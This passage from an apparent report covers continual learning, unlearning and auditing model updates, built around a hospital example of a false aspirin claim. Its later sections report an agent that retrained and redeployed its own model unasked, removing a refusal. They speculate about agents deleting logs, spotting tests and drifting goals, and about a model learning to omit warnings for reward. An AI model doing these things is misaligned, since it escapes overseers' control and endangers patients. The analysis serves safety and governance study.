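where $c(i)$ is how often the new text uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary web text (1,000 here) and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that use it. If every batch uses a slot, the logarithm is zero, so training leaves that slot alone.

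The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions. Its F1 score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, by 71% with a low-rank adapter and by 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. These are relative falls from a low starting point, since the model without a memory layer scored about 0.14 out of 1 when the training steps were too small to have any visible effect. The methods used different optimisers, but sparse memory finetuning also forgot less when they all used the same one.

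*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already trained models and again reports little forgetting, so the hospital might not have to start with a new model.

These experiments tested forgetting, not deletion, but with this design a record of each change would take little storage. Saving the old contents of 500 slots takes about 1 megabyte at two bytes per number, which would largely avoid the storage problem of amnesiac unlearning. Restoring those contents would undo the change exactly if the model had learned nothing since. Otherwise, later facts could have changed some of the same slots. If each of 1,000 facts used 500 slots chosen at random from the million, about 39% of any one fact's slots would also be used by at least one other fact. Related facts, such as two about aspirin, would probably share more slots than they would by random choice.

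### One weight change per document

Sparse memory finetuning still builds each change on the ones before it. Su, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrievable Gradients*, avoid this by never making the changes permanent. Their system, ReGrad, splits documents into passages of up to 200 tokens. For each passage, it computes the gradient for a small adapter and stores it. When a user asks a question, a keyword search finds the three most relevant passages, and the system applies their gradients together:

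$$\theta_q = \theta - \alpha \odot (g_1 + g_2 + g_3)$$

Here $\theta$ is the adapter's fixed starting weights, and $\alpha$ contains the step sizes for its different parts. The model answers with $\theta_q$, and the system then restores $\theta$.

Engineers delete a page by removing its gradients and its entries in the search index. Every gradient was computed from the same starting weights, so no page's gradients depend on another page, and what remains is exactly what the system would have stored without the deleted page. This does not hold if the page was also used to train $\theta$ and $\alpha$.

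That training is necessary because applying ordinary gradients made answers worse than applying none. Using questions with known answers, the researchers apply the gradients of the relevant passages, ask the question without showing the text, and adjust $\theta$ and $\alpha$ to improve the answer. The hospital would need medical questions for this training. When the starting point was trained only on general questions, the medical score of a model with 3 billion weights fell from 59.7 to 45.5. Further training on medical questions raised it to 61.7.

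Su and colleagues also compared ReGrad with ordinary continued training on a growing collection of documents. These are average F1 scores on three question-answering tests, for a Llama model with 8 billion weights:

| Documents | Continued training | ReGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 30.7 | 37.7 |
| 5,000 | 31.4 | 39.6 |
| 7,500 | 31.9 | 42.6 |
| 10,000 | 27.8 | 44.1 |

Across nine tests, ReGrad averaged 64.4 on the same model, compared with 61.3 for a version fine-tuned to answer from retrieved text and 67.3 for gradients and text together. The main drawback is storage. Even for a model with 1 billion weights, each passage's gradient takes up a few hundred kilobytes, while the text itself takes up about one kilobyte. Scores also fell when the system applied many more than three gradients at once, because the less relevant ones interfered.

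### Updates inside the rounding error

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps updates separate from the released model. Developers often release a model with each weight rounded to one of 16 levels, which are stored using 4 bits per weight plus a scale shared by a block of weights. Suppose the levels near one weight are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the file stores 0.4. Any value between 0.3 and 0.5 rounds to the same level. In-cell learning moves the weight only within this interval, or cell, so rounding the updated model gives back the released file.

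The update has the form

$$W = \hat{W} + M \odot \tanh(s\,BA^{\top})$$

where $\hat{W}$ contains the released weights, $M$ is each weight's distance to the nearer edge of its cell, $A$ and $B$ are small trainable matrices, and $s$ is a fixed number. The function $\tanh$ always lies between $-1$ and $1$, so training can't push a weight out of its cell. The researchers checked this on up to 24 billion weights. The only exceptions came late in two long sequences of updates, when a single weight out of 1.4 billion crossed an edge.

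The update is a separate file, and discarding it restores the released model exactly. Although rounding would erase the change, this method taught published Qwen3 and Gemma models 83% to 99% of a set of real facts. Safety tests of the released file therefore don't automatically apply to the updated model, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

Updates made in sequence are less separable. If the first update moves the weight from 0.4 to 0.46, the second starts only 0.04 from the edge. In experiments with a 1.7-billion-weight model, each update left 78% to 85% of the room that remained before it. Engineers can restore the room by rounding the updated weights to make a new release, but that release contains what the earlier updates taught. If the hospital had trained its ten updates this way, it could discard all of them together and return to the original file. Removing only the third would raise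 the same problem as before, because the later updates were trained on top of it.

Liu and colleagues also describe reserving part of each cell for each of several updates. This keeps the sum of the updates inside the cell, but leaves less room for each update and doesn't stop them from affecting one another's answers.

### External stores

An external store avoids these problems for facts the model can look up. Each entry can carry its source, its date and a link to the version it replaced. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, built a store like this, in which an administrator can delete one entry and leave the others unchanged, so deletion is exact within the store itself.

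Their system also screens new entries, mainly by the reputation of the source. In a small test with 10 correct facts and 40 misleading ones, a model answered 13.3% of questions correctly before screening and 100% after. All the correct facts came from reputable sources and none of the misleading ones did, so reputation predicted correctness unusually well. Screening by reputation might well have let the hospital's aspirin pages through, because they arrived with mostly sound material from a supplier the hospital presumably trusted.

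Many stores mark outdated entries as revoked and keep them, which preserves a history for auditors. The mark has an effect only if the software checks it when retrieving an entry. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems for AI agents (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee). They gave each system an old policy that allowed something harmful, such as letting staff send personal data to outside vendors, and a new policy that forbade it. A language model then received the entries each system returned for an ordinary question and chose what to do.

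Graphiti still returned the old policy after the researchers explicitly marked it as revoked. So did mem0, but only after they switched off a filter that is on by default. Both systems ranked the revoked policy first, above its replacement, in all nine scenarios. The models received the text of both policies without the revocation mark and took the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Rates for individual models ranged from 15% to 60% and did not depend on how capable the model was.

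Telling the models to ignore outdated policies lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked entries before the models saw them lowered it to zero, so this simple fix works when revoked entries are reliably marked.

However, a mark is often missing. When the researchers supplied the policy change only as ordinary text, mem0, langmem and cognee recorded no revocation in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti recorded it in four and Zep in six, but Zep doesn't show the mark to the application, so the application can't filter by it. If a pharmacist at the hospital typed a correction as ordinary text, the old aspirin entry might stay in the store unmarked.

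Shen and colleagues built a guard that also checks the returned entries for conflicts and withholds the older entry in each. With plain-text corrections, it stopped all harmful actions on mem0, but on Zep it only reduced them from 364 to 315 out of 810. It also withheld some current entries. An earlier version inferred which entry was older from the order of the search results. On one system without dates, that version withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 100%, so it is worth storing a date with every entry.

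Deleting or marking an entry doesn't withdraw conclusions that an agent has already drawn from it and written back to the store. Shen and colleagues found that a revoked policy could keep its effect through such conclusions. Withdrawing them too would require each entry to link to the entries it came from, as in a truth maintenance system.

### When learning in the weights does better

If external entries are much easier to remove, the hospital needs a good reason to train the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* provides some evidence on this question. Two of its eight methods keep what they learn in text. GEPA rewrites the model's prompt, and ACE maintains a list of advice. The other six change weights or add trained components.

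In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all that gain during the biology stage. Self-distillation, which trains the weights while keeping the model's answers close to those of its previous version, was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

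In another experiment, the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. Each report contains very little useful information, so a method has to learn weak patterns across many reports. After self-distillation on reports from successive years up to 2020, the model predicted later years with about 62% accuracy, compared with about 50% for the untrained model. Both text methods got worse on later years. Accuracy in this task is noisy, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but it makes sense that a short list of advice would miss a pattern that is hard to put into words.

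The methods ranked differently on facts that had changed on Wikipedia. GEPA scored highest on these, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to favour answers that earn a reward, did better at learning changed facts without losing the others.

The comparison didn't include a searchable store, so none of this shows that weights are better than one. A single prompt that a program keeps rewriting can lose old information in a way that separately stored entries don't. Lin and colleagues, who train weights, describe retrieval as the natural current solution for facts. They argue for learning in weights because of skills such as coding, where it is hard to tell which stored entry would help.

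### Sharing and separate removal

PALL gives an unusually direct measurement of how much sharing weights between tasks improves accuracy. With 100 small image tasks in one network, average accuracy was 83.8% when each task had its own weights and 86.1% when later tasks could reuse earlier ones. The version without sharing needs no retraining after a deletion, and none of its remaining weights depend on the deleted task. In this experiment, keeping the weights separate to allow clean removal therefore lowered average accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points.

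Keeping claims separate could do much more harm when a model has to reason from several of them. Suppose one page says that a cough syrup contains aspirin, and another says that children with flu shouldn't take aspirin. The hospital wants its model to warn a parent about the syrup. Under SISA, if the pages are in different shards, no model learns both. Separate adapters have the same problem unless the system loads both. A search for the syrup's name may find only the first page, whether it returns text or gradients. A model trained on both pages together can combine them, but the same training would let it conclude from a false page that the syrup is safe.

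The hospital could keep drug warnings in an external store and use training for skills such as reading a dosing table, where it is less likely to need to remove a single item. It would still have to decide how much the model may learn from its own answers, because training on a transcript that quotes a stored warning can put that warning into the weights.

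## What a self-modifying system needs in order to withdraw what it has learned

Until now, engineers have chosen what the hospital's model trains on. Suppose they hand part of that job to the model, so that it reads incoming pages, selects the ones worth learning from and uses them to write its own training text. A false claim that nobody has noticed can then affect what the model learns next.

Skipping improbable claims can prevent the reader who learns by counting from correcting an error. After $s$ statements that aspirin is safe for all children and $u$ statements that it isn't, this reader gives "safe" a probability of $(1+s)/(2+s+u)$. Suppose the reader also skips any page whose claim has a probability below 30%. If the first two pages falsely say that aspirin is safe, "safe" rises to 75% and "unsafe" falls to 25%, so the reader skips every later page that warns about Reye's syndrome.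 After twenty such warnings, the probability of "safe" would still be 75%, whereas without the rule it would have fallen to 12.5%.

Deleting the two false pages afterwards only brings the estimate back to 50%, because the reader never accepted the twenty warnings. A reader who had never seen the false pages would have accepted all twenty and ended with an estimate of 4.5%.

The counterfactual model therefore needs a new definition. If $P_k$ is all the material on offer for update $k$ and $S$ is the model's way of selecting from it, then

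$$\theta'_k = T\big(\theta'_{k-1},\; S(\theta'_{k-1},\, P_k \setminus C)\big)$$

Engineers can compute this if they have the pages the model rejected, but an ordinary update log lists only the pages used in training. They can't compute it when the missing material is a user's reaction to an answer the model never gave.

### Learning from its own text

Feedback is more direct when a model trains on text it has written. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) had three models, the largest with about 3 billion weights, start from a real book and generate more than 100,000 tokens. Each model made a small update after every 1,024 tokens. Compared with the same models generating text but discarding each update, keeping the updates raised the loss on human-written text by 3.01 for the smallest model, 6.00 for the middle one and 0.40 for the largest.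 A rise of 3.01 makes a typical token about 20 times less probable.

When a frozen copy of the model wrote the text and a separate copy learned from it, over 98% of the damage disappeared in the two smaller models, so machine-written text was not harmful in itself. Replacing 33 of the 105 generated passages with real ones also helped, leaving about 6% of the damage when the replacements were evenly spaced and about 60% when they came in bursts. Nearly all the damage disappeared when each update was tested on independent human-written text before it was kept.

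That last check guards well against general decay, but it probably wouldn't catch the aspirin claim. It measures how well the model predicts ordinary prose, and that kind of measure didn't change when Han and colleagues planted medical falsehoods.

### A model that writes its own training data

The best-known system of this kind is SEAL. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, used it to teach a Qwen model with 7 billion weights the contents of short encyclopedia passages:

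1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of implications. The researchers call this text a self-edit.
2. Software trains an adapter on the passage and the self-edit.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and the share it gets right becomes the self-edit's score.
4. The software does this for five self-edits per passage and keeps the one with the best score.
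5. It trains the model to write more self-edits like the winners, and the cycle starts again.

Without training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to 33.5%, and adding implications written by a model that had not been through steps 3 to 5 raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of the full cycle, the score was 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% achieved by training with implications from the much larger GPT-4.1. When the model learned passages one after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell.

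The correct answers in step 3 come from the passage, so the score measures how well the model has absorbed the passage, not whether it is true. Given the hospital's false page, SEAL would favour whichever wording best got the model to answer that aspirin is safe. The model would also write out implications of the claim, perhaps that a six-year-old with flu can take aspirin, and train on those too, which would make the claim harder to withdraw. But the self-edit is ordinary text, so engineers who save it have a list of the conclusions the model drew and the page it drew them from, information the hospital's log lacks.

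Later systems give the model more control over its own training. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model also writes the instructions for what a self-edit should contain. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), the model takes in a stream of texts and learns where in its weights to make each update. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions, which would let SEAL learn from text that comes without questions. But a model that had misread a dosing table could then repeat the error in its questions and pass its own test.

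### Models that change their own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues removed the training step in November 2026. They gave a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a programming session in which it could read and overwrite its own weights. The model could also run itself up to 20 times to inspect its internal vectors or compare its answers with and without a change to its weights.

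In the main series of eight sessions, the model submitted a change in three and withdrew in five. The best change raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, mainly because fewer answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. Smaller models from the same family did badly. The one with 9 billion weights submitted a change that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

A second task is closer to undoing a change. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with noise, which cut its accuracy from 58.5% to 0%. They told the original model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. The original model compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median, found one that was 1,397 times the median, and capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%. Capping values only in the matrix it had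 identified would have raised accuracy to 55.0%, so most of the remaining shortfall came from unnecessary changes to the other 19.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can locate a fault in its weights and test its own repair. But a learned falsehood is much harder to locate and repair, since it doesn't make a weight a thousand times too large. The model also started with graded answers, so somebody already knew what was right. And the undamaged model did all the diagnosing, whereas the hospital's model would have to examine itself using weights that contain the aspirin claim.

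A model may also be retrained without anyone asking for it. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes a setup in which one model powered both a coding agent and the application the agent maintained. The application translated plain requests into an invented query language and got none of the test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving wrong outputs and asked it to fix this. The agent traced the problem to the shared model, fine-tuned that model and deployed the new version for both the application and future copies of itself.

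Agents proposed this more often when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less often when the application's code offered an obvious fix. They were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it. Irregular also showed that such an update can store sensitive information in the weights and remove a learned refusal. The hospital might therefore have an update that no engineer ordered and that is missing from the monthly log.

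### Five layers that can change

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, offers a way of comparing the places where a self-modifying agent can change. Each layer gets four scores between 0 and 1: how fast it changes ($\mu$), how strongly it affects the rest of the system ($c$), how easily people can reverse it ($r$) and how easily they can observe it ($o$). Together they give a "governance load":

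$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1 - r)}{o + 0.05}$$

| Layer | Observability | Reversibility | Governance load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Alignment training | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Later weight changes | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The self-description is a text file that tells the agent what it is like and how to behave. Anyone can read it and change it back, so its load is low even though it changes fastest. Tallam chose the scores as illustrations rather than measuring them, and the results depend heavily on them. The table uses $\mu = 0.2$ for weights, which assumes that they change slowly. For a model that updates every few hours, $\mu$ might be close to 1, and the load would be 4.5.

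Tallam also describes a ratchet in which a change to the agent's self-description file affects what the agent stores in memory, and that memory may later become training data. Restoring the file therefore does less good the longer people wait. To test the first step, Tallam gave an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini a self-description that called for care and openness about uncertainty, then replaced it with one that called for short, decisive answers. The agent built up memories from conversations in which users asked for speed. Tallam then restored the original description and left the memories in place.

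A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the agent's decisiveness from 1 to 7 on five tasks, such as whether to approve a vendor's contract that day. The average was 2.0 with the original description and no memories, 7.0 after the change, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that survived was

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

The experiment used text memory rather than weights, and it rests on five tasks and one judge model. The 68% also may not be a leftover of the edited description. The training conversations included requests such as "please remember that for this team, speed and momentum matter", and an agent with the original description might well have followed them too. Tallam didn't test an agent that kept the original description throughout and received the same requests. Deleting the memories as well would have restored the starting condition exactly, since nothing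 else had changed. That would not have been possible if the same conversations had gone into the weights.

### Keeping the weights fixed

One response is to forbid weight changes after release. Mao (2026) argues in *From Application-Layer Simulation to Native Meta-Architecture* that the effects of such changes are hard to audit, attribute to a cause and reverse. Mao's design, so far only a proposal, keeps the weights read-only and stores everything the system learns in a separate state that software can save, compare and restore.

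Withdrawal is easiest for the hospital in this case, because the false claim would be an entry that a pharmacist could delete. It is harder in Mao's own version, where much of the separate state consists of internal vectors. Engineers could restore an old copy of those vectors, but they couldn't tell by reading them that one was about aspirin.

The design's main drawback is that it limits what the system can learn. Mao accepts that the design is justified only if changes outside the weights are enough for the job. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that such changes are enough for the hardest work. In a passage quoted in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, he argues that a system inventing new fields of knowledge couldn't keep them all in its context window. Answering questions about fevers is much less demanding, so the objection has little force for the hospital.

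### Allowing updates under outside control

A second position accepts weight changes but keeps the log, the checkpoints and the decision to adopt an update outside the model. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, state a version of it with a guarantee. A self-change has to pass two gates. The first requires its error rate on a separate test set to be clearly lower than before:

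$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \le \text{error}_{\text{old}} - (2\varepsilon + \tau)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ allows for the gap between measured and true error, and $\tau$ is the required improvement. The second gate caps the model's capacity, meaning the range of patterns it could fit, because a system that keeps enlarging itself can eventually fit its data perfectly without learning anything general. With high probability, every change that passes both gates lowers the true error by at least $\tau$.

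The guarantee also limits how often the system can change. An error rate can't fall below zero, so a model that starts at 10% and must cut its error rate by at least one percentage point with each change can make at most ten changes. In one of the researchers' experiments, the gated system accepted a few early changes and then accepted no more. The theory assumes that the questions always come from the same source, whereas the hospital must keep teaching its model about new drug recalls.

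The gates would not have stopped the aspirin claim either. If update three corrected 300 answers out of 10,000 but made the only answer about aspirin for children wrong, it would pass easily. This position helps once somebody has found the claim, because the engineers then have what they need to rerun the training without the false pages. Someone also has to check often enough to find it. Tallam argues that reviews should keep pace with the deepest layer that is changing, so a yearly audit is too infrequent for monthly updates.

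### Training the model to report what it learns

Training a model to report what it has learned could help hospital staff find a claim without reading every document in the logs. For example, if the model volunteered "in March I learned that aspirin is safe for all children", a pharmacist would know which claim to examine. Continual learning might help with this kind of reporting. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an agent with detailed memories of its past actions could justify its decisions better, provided that it is honest. Today a model often has to explain an answer after the software has removed its earlier reasoning from the context.

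Existing tools are still some way from producing that sentence, and even an accurate report would present the claim as true. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from its users, cites evidence that models have difficulty correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback and that models acting as judges have systematic biases. An update could also damage the model's ability to report, because that ability depends on the same weights the update changes.

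### Judging behaviour alone

A reader could reasonably ask why any of this matters if the model gives good advice. The same advice has the same effect on a child with flu, whatever the model's weights contain. People can also measure behaviour now, and Tallam recommends testing it regularly wherever they can't inspect a system directly.

This position works well for the aspirin claim once somebody has found the problem, but badly before then, because no one has a reason to include aspirin in the test. Even a good test result is weak evidence that later updates won't revive the claim.

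The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) raises two further difficulties with testing a model that learns continuously. The model may learn to recognise the style of a test and answer more cautiously there than elsewhere, and the test questions may end up in its training data. The article suggests also monitoring the internal mechanisms behind important behaviours, such as refusals, after every batch of updates. It acknowledges that current methods describe a fixed model and can't yet follow a mechanism as the model learns. Even if they could, the hospital would have to know in advance which mechanism to watch.

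### Whether an outside record is enough

Reflective access is a system's ability to identify its own learned claims and the grounds for them. It isn't necessary for withdrawing a claim that someone else has found. The engineers can rerun the updates using the log, the saved pages and checkpoint two, whether or not the model reports having learned the claim.

The record doesn't help to find the claim in the first place, though, and it contains the model's conclusions only if the model writes them down, as in SEAL. Even imperfect reflective access would be useful as a source of things to check.

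A system that is supposed to withdraw claims without human help needs more than either. Suppose the counting reader had perfect reflective access. It would look up its grounds for believing that aspirin is safe for all children and find two statements for the claim and none against, because the evidence against it is in the pages the reader skipped. Harman thought that people may keep a belief until they meet a special reason to doubt it, but this reader throws those reasons away. It would have to keep the rejected pages and use something other than its present beliefs, such as a trusted reference work or a pharmacist, to decide when to reopen them.

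The record should also be stored where the system can't change or delete it. The agent in Irregular's experiment replaced a model during an ordinary repair. An agent with the same access to the log and checkpoints might delete them to free up disk space.

### When goals change as well

A model that learns on the job may change its goals as well as its beliefs. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this could happen. First, developers choose training environments with some care, but a deployed agent learns from whatever its job rewards, much as people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time. Second, an agent might notice conflicts among its goals, resolve them by adopting a simpler, broader goal, and save the result. Third, goals could spread between copies of a model through shared memories or updates.

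According to this argument, all three routes are worse when updates are unreadable and can take the model arbitrarily far from the version developers tested. The argument relies mostly on analogies with people, and the article notes that other researchers disagree about what would make an agent revise its goals. It also predicts that better character training will make large changes harder. Irregular's result gives the first route some support, since a single unrequested update removed a trained refusal, but losing a refusal is a smaller change than acquiring a new goal.

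In the hospital, the model might earn a reward whenever a nurse accepts its answer straight away. Warnings slow nurses down, so it would gradually learn to leave them out. If asked directly, it would still answer that children shouldn't take aspirin, but its fever plans would no longer mention Reye's syndrome. This change would come from thousands of small approvals, most of them for good answers, so there would be no false page to remove. A pharmacist can look up whether a claim is true, but the hospital has to decide how to weigh nurses' time against a rare danger.

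### Rules written for a finished product

Most safety testing is designed for models that developers train, freeze, have tested and then release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a test report on a continually updated model describes a version that users no longer encounter. An inspector who examined the hospital's model in month two would have found nothing wrong with its advice on aspirin, but the inspector's report would have been out of date a month later.

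Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, finds the same assumption in legislation. Parts of the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which serves as a rough measure of what a model can do. That measure becomes less reliable if a model gains abilities while in use. Rules that target the developer's practices have a similar weakness, because important changes may happen after the developer no longer controls the model.

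Liu and colleagues, who developed in-cell learning, consider the loss of certification the main drawback of learning after release, because test reports and outside approvals all refer to one exact file.

The Oxford article proposes limits on how far a model may drift before someone retests it, mandatory logs of what it has learned, a separation between parts that learn and parts that don't, and continuous certification in place of a single approval. It does not describe any of these as fully developed. A drift limit based on average behaviour could miss a single changed answer about aspirin. Continuous monitoring would be more likely to catch it, but Wilf-Townsend warns that it raises privacy concerns, which would be serious in a hospital, where monitoring would cover conversations about patients.

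Liability is also harder to assign when a model keeps learning. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose everyday use of a model slowly teaches it to discriminate illegally. The agent causes the change unintentionally, while the developer, who understands the risk far better, no longer controls the model. If a child became ill after taking aspirin, the developer, the hospital and the supplier of the false pages could each blame the others, and without an update log a court might be unable to establish where the model got the claim.
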